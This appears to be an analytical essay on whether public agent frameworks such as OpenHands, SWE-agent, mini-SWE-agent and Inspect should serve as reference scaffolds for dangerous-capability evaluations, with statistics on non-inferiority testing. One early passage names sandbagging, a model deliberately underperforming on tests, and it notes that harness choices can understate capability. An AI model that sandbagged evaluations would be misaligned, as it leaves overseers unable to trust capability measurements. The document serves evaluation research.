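# Open-source agent frameworks as a reference standard for dangerous-capability evaluations

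## Inability claims, agent scaffolds and the public frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model fails these tests before release, its developer can argue that releasing it is safe because it could not do the harmful thing even if asked. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) phrase this inability claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from arguments that safeguards will prevent a capable model from causing harm, or that a capable model will behave well of its own accord. They regard inability as the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and judged that developers were then largely relying on it.

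An inability claim usually forms part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. A weak test should therefore count against the developer, but it also produces the low score the developer needs to support its claim.

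Most of the harms in question take many steps, so evaluators test the model as an agent. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To search a server for a weakness it needs a program around it that gives it tools, feeds back the results and decides when it stops. That program is the scaffold. The harness is the whole test set-up: scaffold, tools, prompts, budget, task environment and scoring. (Many writers use the two words interchangeably.)

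If a model finds the flaw in such a test without being given the answer, it can find flaws of that kind, however clumsy the scaffold. A failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the inability claim covers every set-up a determined user might build and the evaluator has tried only one. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 300 software bugs to repair. The same model repaired 33 of them (11 per cent) with a bare Linux shell and a worked example in the prompt, and 54 (18 per cent) with an interface designed for language models. An evaluator who had only the shell would have reported 11 per cent and had no evidence from the test that the model could reach 18.

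Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and underelicitation is a result below what better elicitation would have produced. Goemans and colleagues divide underelicitation by cause into a prosaic kind, where the evaluators did not try hard enough, and sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. Comparing scaffolds helps mainly with the prosaic kind, since a sandbagging model can underperform in any scaffold. A result can also become outdated, because people keep improving scaffolds after a model's release. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, after which the developer must write a new safety case.

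### Where a run can lose a solvable task

The simplest agent design is the ReAct (reasoning and acting) loop, in which the model reasons, takes one action, sees the result and repeats. The *ReAct Agent* documentation from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, includes an example for capture-the-flag exercises, a standard form of security test in which the agent must find a secret string hidden on a target machine. The agent in the example has a command line, a text editor and three attempts at the answer. It can fail at each stage of the run for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge of security.

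A run starts with a prompt that sets the task, the tools and the form of the answer. Removing the worked demonstration from the prompt cut the share of bugs that SWE-agent fixed in the software-repair tests from 18.0 to 16.3 per cent. A model that behaves like a chat assistant may also stop to ask a question, which nobody will answer in an automated test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deep Agent* page describes a newer agent design whose default prompt instructs the model to adopt reasonable defaults instead.

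The model then replies with some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or edit a file. If the format is wrong, a crude scaffold may record a failure, whereas SWE-agent returns an error message and prompts the model again until the reply is valid. A model may also write that it is about to use a tool and then not call it. Some ReAct loops treat the missing call as the end of the run, but the UK institute's version reminds the model to continue or submit.

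Refusals matter more for inability claims than on an ordinary benchmark. An inability claim is about the model without its safeguards, so a harness that scores a refusal as a failure is measuring the safeguard. Some refusals are borderline, and a simple retry gets past them. The UK AI Security Institute's ReAct agent leaves retries off unless the evaluator turns them on, according to the function signature in the institute's *inspect_ai.agent* reference. Meridian Labs (2026), which maintains a package for running commercial coding agents in tests, made three retries the default for Anthropic's Claude Code in March 2026.

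The scaffold then executes the command. Many agents keep one shell session open throughout the run. The *FAQ* for mini-SWE-agent, a small public scaffold, explains why its developers gave that up. The scaffold cannot easily tell when a command has finished, a bad command can kill the session, and interrupting a command can garble all later output. Their scaffold instead starts a new process for each command, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next step and the model has to repeat it.

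Release notes are a good record of more mundane faults. In the first four months of 2026, Meridian Labs fixed a login failure inside the test environment that produced no error message, raised a time limit on OpenAI model requests from 5 minutes to 60, and began restarting Claude Code automatically after crashes. The notes do not give the number of runs each fault spoiled, but any of these faults could cause a task the model was able to solve to be recorded as a failure, and a score table would not show the error.

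The scaffold returns each command's output to the model, and the amount it returns affects the success rate. SWE-agent displays a file 100 lines at a time. When Yang and colleagues cut the window to 30 lines, the success rate fell from 18.0 to 14.3 per cent, and when they displayed whole files, it fell to 12.7 per cent. Those figures come from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that could take in much less text than current models, so the best window size today is probably different.

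Long runs eventually fill the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Scaffolds can prevent this by compaction, which shortens the history given to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* guide lists several methods, which by default start when the window is 90 per cent full. The scaffold can replace the conversation with a summary written by a model, delete old reasoning and all but the three most recent tool results, or drop the oldest fifth of the messages. Any of these methods may remove a password that appeared early in the run. The institute's ReAct agent does no compaction by default and ends the run when the window is full. Shortening the history can also improve performance. SWE-agent solved 18.0 per cent of tasks when it reduced all but the last five results to a single line each, compared with 15.0 per cent when it kept the full history.

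A run ends when the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. Yang and colleagues allowed four dollars per task, and SWE-agent automatically submitted whatever edits existed when a run reached that limit. Seven per cent of the tasks it solved came from these automatic submissions and would otherwise have counted as failures. A budget limit is harsher in security work, because an unfinished search for a flag leaves nothing to submit, whereas an unfinished repair can still pass its tests.

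Scoring is part of the harness more than the scaffold, but the two interact. In the capture-the-flag example, the scorer checks whether the answer contains the right string. By default the model gets one attempt, so a wrong answer ends the run. If three attempts are allowed, the model can keep working after its first wrong answer. Real attackers often learn immediately that a guess has failed, so a single attempt is a strict test of some attacks.

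### The public frameworks

A public framework is a scaffold, or a kit for building scaffolds, whose code anyone can download and run. The best known grew out of research on automated software repair, much of it shaped by the benchmark SWE-bench. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. A model passes a task if its change to the code makes the project's tests succeed.

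OpenHands is the largest of them. A core team develops it with hundreds of outside contributors. Its agent works in a file system, a terminal and a web browser, and the original paper, *OpenHands* (2024), describes a set of general actions meant to cover most of what software engineers and analysts do. The team has since rebuilt the agent software from scratch. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old version had more than 140 configuration fields spread over competing layers, and that two runs with identical settings could diverge. The new version fixes the configuration at the start and logs every event, so users can replay a run. It works with models from more than 100 providers, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it.

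In a 15-day comparison in live use, the rebuilt OpenHands had 61 per cent fewer failures attributable to the system, which means that results from the old version included a fair number of failures that the model did not cause. The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues name test software work and general assistance, not dangerous capabilities.

A group at Princeton University built SWE-agent on the idea that a language model is a new kind of computer user and needs its own interface, as human programmers need a good editor. They gave the model commands for finding files, searching inside them, scrolling and editing, on top of the ordinary Linux shell. An automatic syntax check rejects broken edits before they take effect. The group tuned this interface by hand on practice tasks from SWE-bench, using GPT-4 Turbo. The interface also worked with a second model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but the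 group designed it for software repair.

The same researchers, now at Princeton and Stanford, have largely moved on from it and advise most users to choose mini-SWE-agent, whose central agent class is about 100 lines of Python. The model's only tool is the bash command line, and the scaffold appends each step to the history. The developers argue that much of the special interface of 2024 became unnecessary as models improved, and report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solves 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, in this scaffold. They recommend it as a baseline because it keeps the focus on the model. Lieret and Jimenez (2026) released an update, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, in May.

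The maintainers of SWE-bench use mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms, and they state that they do not tune the set-up to reach higher scores. This policy is sensible for a ranking but awkward for an inability claim, which depends on how high the score could go. They also caution that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracted the command from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue a formal tool call. Even in a scaffold this small, such a change may affect the score.

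Agentless, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released in 2024, is a fixed pipeline for repairing code rather than an agent in the same sense. It prompts the model to locate the faulty code and write several candidate repairs, then runs tests to choose among them. Because the model never decides what to do next, the procedure is inexpensive to run and easy to inspect, but it doesn't allow the exploring and backtracking that an intrusion into an unfamiliar network requires.

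Unlike all of these, Inspect is built for evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute maintains it as a general framework in which an evaluator combines a set of tasks, an agent, an isolated environment and a scorer. Its built-in ReAct agent comes with only a tool for submitting an answer, and the evaluator supplies the rest, typically a command line and a text editor. The institute tells users to compare any more complex agent with the ReAct agent, and says it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that beats it across varied tasks. The institute's extension *Inspect Cyber* (2025) supports security evaluations of agents.

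The institute has nevertheless built a more elaborate agent for long tasks, with helper agents, a memory that survives compaction and a planning tool. It says the ReAct agent can lose context on long tasks and does not reliably break them into parts. On shorter but still difficult security and command-line benchmarks, it observed no difference among the ReAct agent, the more elaborate agent and Claude Code. It gives no figures for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how large a difference it could have missed.

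Claude Code runs inside Inspect through a package called inspect_swe. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* guide says that the commercial agent works inside the isolated test environment and its requests to a model pass back through Inspect. The evaluator can therefore run the agent with any model, impose the usual limits on time and text, and keep a full log. Meridian Labs added OpenAI's Codex CLI to the package in September 2025, and by May 2026 it had also added Google's Gemini CLI, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode.

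The version history in Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026) lists about 70 releases of the wrapper between August 2025 and November 2026. The agents inside it change too. In February 2026, Meridian Labs went back to downloading the latest stable version of Claude Code by default. Two evaluators who name the same agent a month apart may therefore have run different software.

Apart from Inspect, these frameworks were built for programming. They can still be used for other work, since an agent can run any security tool the evaluator installs through the command line. But the developers had programming in mind, so they did most of their tuning and debugging on tasks where the goal is to make a failing test pass.

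### What "meeting the baseline" can mean

If a developer reports that its harness meets the baseline of a public framework, the plainest reading is that the evaluators ran the framework itself. An outsider can easily check this if the report includes the version and settings. Without them, readers learn almost nothing from the claim, because agents with the same name can differ greatly in capability. For example, Inspect's ReAct agent is much weaker with one attempt and no compaction than with three attempts and summaries of its history.

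The developer might mean instead that its own scaffold scores at least as well as the public one. Supporting that claim takes an experiment in which the same model attempts the same tasks in both scaffolds with the same budget. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the same 300 tasks, the average score changed little, but the outcomes on individual tasks changed considerably. With the 30 or 40 tasks of a typical security suite, this random variation could easily mask a small deficit. The choice of shared tasks also matters, because equal scores on software repair are weak evidence of equal scores on network intrusion.

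Or the developer might mean that its scaffold has the same features: file editing, search, compaction and retries. A reviewer can check a list of features without running anything, but the list is poor evidence of performance. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many human editors do. The model paged through every match until it ran short of money or context, and it solved 12.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 15.7 per cent when it had no search tool. A checklist would have rated the scaffold with the search tool higher, even though it solved fewer tasks. The success of mini-SWE-agent, which has almost no features, is further evidence that a feature list is a poor guide to performance.

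Evaluators must decide what authority a public framework should have, and there are four main positions. The first is to test every model in one fixed public scaffold, which would make results comparable across developers and over time. The second is to treat public frameworks as a floor, so that every harness would have to do at least as well, though that would not necessarily be enough. The third is to use the leaders of public leaderboards as the reference, which would raise the standard as scaffolds improved. The fourth and most demanding is to judge a harness by what a capable attacker could build around the model, whether or not anyone has published it.

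## The case for one fixed public scaffold

Suppose one developer reports that its model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 55 per cent. If each company built its own scaffold, a regulator cannot tell from these numbers whether the gap comes from the models or the scaffolds. People who favour a single fixed scaffold want to remove that doubt by running every model in the same one, so that the model is the main difference between two results, whether they come from different companies or different years.

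*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) turns this into a rule. Evaluators comparing models should hold the scaffold fixed or match it closely across models, but when they compare finished agent products, each developer can bring its own. On this view, an evaluator who tunes the scaffold separately for each model is comparing products rather than models.

A simple scaffold helps because any added feature may suit some models better than others. SWE-agent's commands, which its developers tuned with GPT-4 Turbo, may not be best for another company's model. A ReAct loop with a command line has fewer features that could favour one model over another. Publishing the code lets outsiders rerun the test and look for faults.

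Developers' incentives are another reason to use a fixed public scaffold. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they have good reason to build the best scaffold they can. But a developer that hopes to release its model benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and a private scaffold gives it many ways to get one without falsifying anything. It can allow one attempt instead of three, end the run when the context window fills up, or count refusals as failures. Outsiders see only the score, and each of these choices has an innocent explanation, such as cost.

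This can happen without bad faith. Engineers look for bugs when a result surprises them, so they are less likely to check a low score that the company was hoping for. If a regulator names the scaffold before the model exists, the developer loses most of these choices, and a reviewer who doubts the score can rerun the test.

The regulator would also have to fix the settings, including the number of attempts and the compaction method. Even then, the developer would control the model. If a company trains its model heavily on its own tools and never on the public scaffold's, the model might score lower on the official test even though the scaffold has not changed.

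### Three fixed set-ups

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a fixed set-up to track how quickly models are improving at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It runs each model on the whole suite and works out how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

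Every model gets a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above the trend. If AISI had upgraded its scaffold or raised the token cap that spring, nobody could have told how much of the jump came from the models.

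AISI does not say in the post which scaffold it used or whether outsiders can obtain the tasks. The example therefore supports using a fixed evaluation setup much more strongly than it supports using a public one.

SWE-bench's "bash only" ranking is fully public. The original ranking accepted any system that could repair software, and its leading entries ranged from simple loops to systems that generate several solutions and review them. In 2025 the maintainers added the "bash only" ranking, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, because SWE-bench was originally meant to evaluate language models rather than whole systems. By May 2026 it had become the default view of SWE-bench Verified. The evaluation company Vals AI also chose a minimal command-line harness, because developers were using different methods to report their SWE-bench scores.

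The maintainers publish instructions for rerunning the evaluation, and each entry carries the scaffold's version number, so readers can see when the scaffold has changed. Keeping a scaffold constant is hard. Version 2 of mini-SWE-agent changed how the model issues commands and how the temperature is set, which controls how random a model's output is. SWE-bench's maintainers set the temperature to zero in version 1 wherever the model allowed this, but they don't set it in version 2.

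The broadest of the three set-ups comes from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026). In *A Unified Framework for the Evaluation of LLM Agentic Capabilities*, they took seven existing agent benchmarks that each came with their own scaffold and reran them all in one ReAct agent, built on the company Hugging Face's public library smolagents. The group gave each agent 20 steps, covered 15 models in more than 400,000 runs, and released the code. They write that the framework "does not claim that one scaffold is uniquely correct", and they aim to hold the main choices constant so that readers can interpret the scores.

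The results make a good case for testing models on a fixed scaffold. On a database benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7 to 63.3 per cent when the scaffold changed but the tool and scoring rule stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the original scaffold, which often failed to extract a correct database query from the model's text. Other scores fell, including that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which dropped from 81.1 to 45.6 per cent on simulated customer service for a shop. The original version of that benchmark had supplied specialised prompts and tool formats.

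The second result is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a framework to show that a model lacks a capability. An evaluator who had run only the uniform scaffold would have reported 45.6 per cent for a model that had already scored 81.1 per cent on the same benchmark. The lower score may well be fairer for comparing models, but it underestimates what the model can do by 35 points.

The framework also shows how easily an evaluator can fix one part of a harness while changing another. On an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o scored 61.2 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 20.0. In the unified framework the order reversed, with GPT-3.5 at 55.7 and GPT-4o at 28.7. But Zhu and colleagues had also changed the simulated customer. The original benchmark used a customer based on GPT-4 for every agent. They suspected that this favoured GPT-4o, so they replaced it with a customer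 from the same model family as the agent. Because the two models shared a scaffold but faced different customers, the reversal is weak evidence about which is the better agent.

No scaffold is equally fair to models of different ages, either. Zhu and colleagues' agent requires the model to issue formal tool calls. Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model without training in tool calls, had to write them out as text instead, and formatting errors often caused it to fail tasks. Its score on a web-browsing benchmark fell from 19 per cent to zero. Anyone running a long-term comparison has to choose between an old interface that no longer suits new models and a new one that old models cannot use.

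### An upper estimate

A claim that a model lacks a capability depends on how high its score could go, which even a perfectly consistent test can underestimate. AISI says that its token cap and simple scaffold artificially lower success rates, so its results understate what models can do with more tokens and stronger scaffolds. In return, these limits let AISI measure and compare horizons.

That is a reasonable trade-off for an organisation tracking the speed of progress. A developer who used the same number to argue that a model could not carry out longer attacks would be misusing it. AISI uses the cap partly because, without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. When AISI removed the cap, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the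 sixth.

Government guidance on evaluation also distinguishes between comparing models and finding their limits. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way. How far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, since testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a good one. The guidance does not formally cover agent evaluations, but it states that its practices apply to many of them.

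The distinction weakens the argument for a single scaffold, because much of the comparability comes from other parts of the harness, such as the tasks and scoring. A regulator could require the same tasks and scoring from every developer and let each use the scaffold that worked best with its model. The results would be less useful for ranking models but would better measure what each model could do.

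A fixed scaffold looks better suited to a more modest, comparative safety argument, in which the developer claims only that its model is no more capable than one people can already use. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made such comparisons for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 70 hacking tasks with the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens and used its full suite of 96 tasks, each still matched the same Claude model.

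This is the best evidence for the fixed set-up, since it suggests that a test with a small token budget can rank models correctly even when it understates the abilities of all of them. But the matches did not hold on a longer test. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has few such networks, and the network attack differs from the short tasks in more than its budget. Still, a developer relying on the short tasks alone would have picked the wrong counterpart for at least one kind of attack.

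AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. A test that treats every model alike may still underestimate some more than others.

### Lowering the danger threshold

Defenders of a fixed scaffold can reply that a known error does little harm. If the scaffold understates every model's capabilities by the same proportion, the regulator can lower the danger threshold by that proportion, just as someone whose scale reads ten per cent light can still enforce a weight limit. Suppose models with strong elicitation can handle tasks *k* times as long as the fixed test suggests, and the regulator considers a model dangerous if it can handle tasks of *D* hours. The regulator can then set the threshold at *D*/*k* hours on the fixed test, and nobody has to run the more expensive test with strong elicitation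 on every model.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (summer 2026) gives a rough value for *k* where the only improvement is a larger token budget. The leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so *k* is about 7. If the regulator thought a 28-hour horizon dangerous, it would set the alarm at 4 hours on the capped test.

But *k* is growing. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. If both trends are exponential, each time the capped horizon doubles, the horizon at 50 million tokens roughly triples (2 to the power 1.6 is about 3). A model would therefore pass the dangerous 28 hours when its capped horizon was only about 3 hours, too low to trigger the alarm. By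 the time it reached 4 hours on the capped test, its horizon at 50 million tokens would be about 42 hours.

How much this matters depends on how old the calibration is. If the capped horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the alarm in this example comes less than two months late. If the regulator kept the same factor through another doubling, the delay would be about three and a half months, and it would keep growing. These figures are only illustrative, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so even the 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolated, and the calculation leaves out any gain from a better scaffold. Still, it seems the threshold reply can work for a while if someone keeps measuring *k*.

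The growth of *k* also weakens the cap's usefulness for comparing the speed of progress over time, which is why AISI chose it. AISI now says the estimated doubling rate depends partly on the budget. The fixed test measures progress consistently at 2.5 million tokens, but capabilities grow faster for an attacker with more money to spend on tokens.

A factor that differs between models is harder to handle than one that drifts, because no single threshold is right for all of them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, a design with separate planning, acting and rating agents did better than a ReAct loop for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's and OpenAI's. A regulator that used the ReAct loop as its standard and applied one correction to every model would have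 corrected too little for Anthropic's models or too much for the others. GAIA does not test dangerous capabilities, and five models are a small sample, but the finding is a direct counterexample to the idea that one scaffold understates all models equally.

Zhu and colleagues' limit of 20 steps had a similarly uneven effect. They sorted the failures of four recent models by cause. Running out of steps accounted for 32 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 25 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's, whereas faulty reasoning accounted for 72 per cent of Qwen3-235B's. More steps would presumably have helped the first two models more than the third. If all models are held to the same threshold, those whose capabilities the test understates most are the most likely to pass when they should not.

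Lowering the threshold does not help on tasks that no model can complete in the fixed set-up. No model that AISI tested could complete AISI's simulated corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an evaluation scores only completion and caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens, a dangerous model and a harmless one both score zero, and no threshold can separate them. An evaluator can count completed steps instead, but then has to know how partial progress on a small budget predicts success on a large one.

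A cautious regulator might respond by choosing a *k* large enough to cover the model whose capabilities the test understates most. The regulator would then flag many models that pose no danger, and their developers would reasonably ask to submit better evidence from tests with larger budgets and stronger scaffolds.

Someone therefore has to do the expensive elicitation on at least some models, if only to measure the cheap test's error. Cost is an obstacle because, as AISI pointed out in March 2026, a reliable estimate of a model's ceiling takes many tasks and repeated runs. So far, AISI has tested leading models at several budgets and looked for the smallest budget beyond which a model stops reaching harder tasks. A fixed public scaffold could supply routine readings between such studies, but any claim that a model lacks a capability would depend on the stronger harness used to calibrate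 the scaffold.

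## The case for public frameworks as a minimum to beat

A developer that builds a stronger harness than the official one still has to convince outsiders that it is stronger. Proponents of using public frameworks as a minimum offer an easy way to check. The developer can use any harness, provided its model does at least as well in it as in a public framework.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, says that a company may keep its scaffold private but should then compare it with public ones. The company can run the same model in the most powerful relevant open-source scaffold and compare the results, or it can run its own scaffold on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, where public scaffolds already provide a baseline.

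Under this rule, a developer can still tailor the scaffold to its model, which it couldn't do if every developer had to use the same fixed scaffold. It can also keep its methods secret, since a reviewer needs only the two scores and the settings used to produce them.

### Which failures count against the model

In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, asks evaluators to give the model the best available scaffold and tools. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. METR published some baseline agents but added that "we expect labs to have significantly better agents", for example with better web browsing or more computation behind each action.

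No evaluator can try every improvement, so the guidelines sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a better prompt or a little training would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly any task. METR's examples include agent code that cuts off the task instructions, ethical refusals, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. Evaluators should correct all such failures, even during the final test. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

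A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in the run. Evaluators should try in good faith to fix real failures on a separate set of development tasks, but any that appear in the final test count against the model.

Trade-offs are failures that are easy to correct on one task, but correcting them may make the agent worse at another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. METR lets evaluators correct trade-offs during the final test. They can also work on the most important ones beforehand and accept the rest.

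Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of a set of tasks in the developer's harness and 40 per cent in a free public agent with the same budget. If the gap is too large to be luck, the developer's harness understates what the model can do, and closing the gap takes some porting work but no new techniques. That comes close to METR's definition of a spurious failure. The gap could also reflect a trade-off, if the public agent does worse on other kinds of task. Under the guidelines, evaluators who have several versions of a scaffold should use the one that performs best, so the developer should report 40 per cent.

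Public frameworks also change which failures count as spurious and which count as real. METR counts a failure as real if fixing it would require tooling that is laborious to build. Once somebody publishes that tooling, most of the labour is no longer needed. A failure that an evaluator could fairly have called real one year may be spurious the next, so a regulator would have to update the minimum from time to time.

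Deciding which failures are real takes judgement, and a developer that wants a low score could count too many as real. METR therefore wants a written explanation for each failed run, which a third party can check against the transcript. Reruns should never be used to lower the total score. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A developer that had seen a public agent do far better could not honestly sign that declaration.

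The same idea appears in METR's companion protocol, where one question is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance. Running a public framework is about the easiest way to find out.

METR labelled this material version 0.1 and warned that the guidelines are labour-intensive and that misclassified failures could push the result in either direction. It had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Comparing two scores requires much less judgement, which is a large part of the appeal of using public frameworks as a minimum.

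Comparison with a public framework can expose a bad scaffold, but not a fault elsewhere in the harness that holds both scaffolds back. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. The model's time horizon, here the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was 2 hours 42 minutes on the full set and 3 hours 28 minutes without seven problem tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion. A public agent would probably have struggled with the same tasks, so the developer's scaffold would have matched it despite the faults.

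### Public agents that lost to a simpler one

An experiment that METR published alongside the guidelines shows why "a public framework" is too vague as a minimum. METR ran agents built on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming exercises, broken servers and research questions, with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. None of the agents had trained on the tasks, and METR had not used the tasks to develop the scaffolds.

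METR's basic scaffold had a short prompt and tools for shell commands and Python. GPT-4 scored 30 per cent (±6 points) with it. The most elaborate scaffold added tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. At each step it also generated eight possible actions and chose among them with a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. GPT-4 scored 38 per cent (±6 points) with this scaffold, but the gain was not statistically significant.

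METR also ran two well-known public agents of the time, an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold. METR had given the LangChain agent the basic scaffold's command tools, which handled long outputs and commands that hung. Without those tools, it performed very poorly.

The models behind these results are now obsolete, question-answering tasks carried more than half the weight, and only two of the 195 tasks were classed as cybersecurity. METR also had to modify AutoGPT to run it, and those changes may have caused some of its deficit. But the lesson about minimum standards does not depend on the exact scores. If a regulator in 2024 had asked developers to match "a public agent framework", a developer could have chosen AutoGPT and passed with a scaffold that performed worse than a prompt and two tools.

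Public scaffolds can still be weak. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, in two scaffolds. Devstral-2, an open-weight model from Mistral, solved 63.5 per cent of the tasks in a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves, but 34.9 per cent in R2E-Gym, a published scaffold with more features. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in R2E-Gym, did better there, solving 34.4 per cent compared with 31.4 per cent in the minimal scaffold.

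If R2E-Gym were the minimum, a developer could lose well over a third of Devstral-2's successes and still pass. So the rule has to specify a framework, its version and its settings, and ideally someone has checked that the framework suits the model being tested. The framework must also work under the test's rules. METR had trouble finding stronger public agents for its experiment because some published designs rely on the agent submitting several answers and learning from the feedback, which METR's tasks did not allow.

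### How many tasks a floor test needs

Suppose a regulator has named the framework and requires the developer to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its scaffold scores at most 5 percentage points below the framework's score. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The numbers below are hypothetical.

If two scaffolds each run the same model once on the same tasks, one could plausibly succeed where the other fails on 20 per cent of them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. If its success rates on that third are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, two runs of the same agent would differ in outcome on about 11 per cent of all tasks in that range. Runs with two different scaffolds should differ more often.

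*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores task by task, which removes noise from differences in task difficulty. Each task is assigned +1 if only the developer's scaffold solves it, -1 if only the public one does, and 0 if both or neither do. When the two scaffolds have the same total score, the variance of these values equals the share of tasks on which they disagree, 0.20. The standard error of the average over *n* tasks is the square root of 0.20/*n*.

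If the two scaffolds' results differ on 24 of the 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 4.1 points. The lower confidence bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference, so if the scores are equal, the bound is about -6.7 points. The developer's scaffold then fails, because it could be 6 points worse than the public one and still produce equal scores fairly often. To pass, it would have to win 14 of the 24 tasks and lose 10.

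To have an 80 per cent chance of passing when the scaffolds are truly equal, the developer needs

*n* = 0.20 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 495 tasks.

| Tasks, one run per scaffold | Lower bound if the scores are equal | Chance of passing if the scaffolds are truly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | -11.6 points | 17% |
| 120 | -6.7 points | 34% |
| 250 | -4.7 points | 55% |
| 495 | -3.3 points | 80% |

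Few dangerous-capability suites have 495 tasks. Finding no statistically significant difference between the scaffolds is a poor test of whether the developer's scaffold meets the minimum, because small experiments rarely find significant differences. If the developer's scaffold were truly 8 points worse, an ordinary significance test on 120 tasks would miss the deficit about half the time, while the scaffold would pass the non-inferiority test only about 1 per cent of the time. The non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, so a developer that runs too few tasks makes it harder to show that its own scaffold is good enough.

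The calculation also understates the error when tasks are related, because it treats every task as independent. Ten tasks from one family may all fail for the same reason. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. A suite like METR's, with 195 tasks in 12 families, may therefore provide much less information than 195 independent tasks would.

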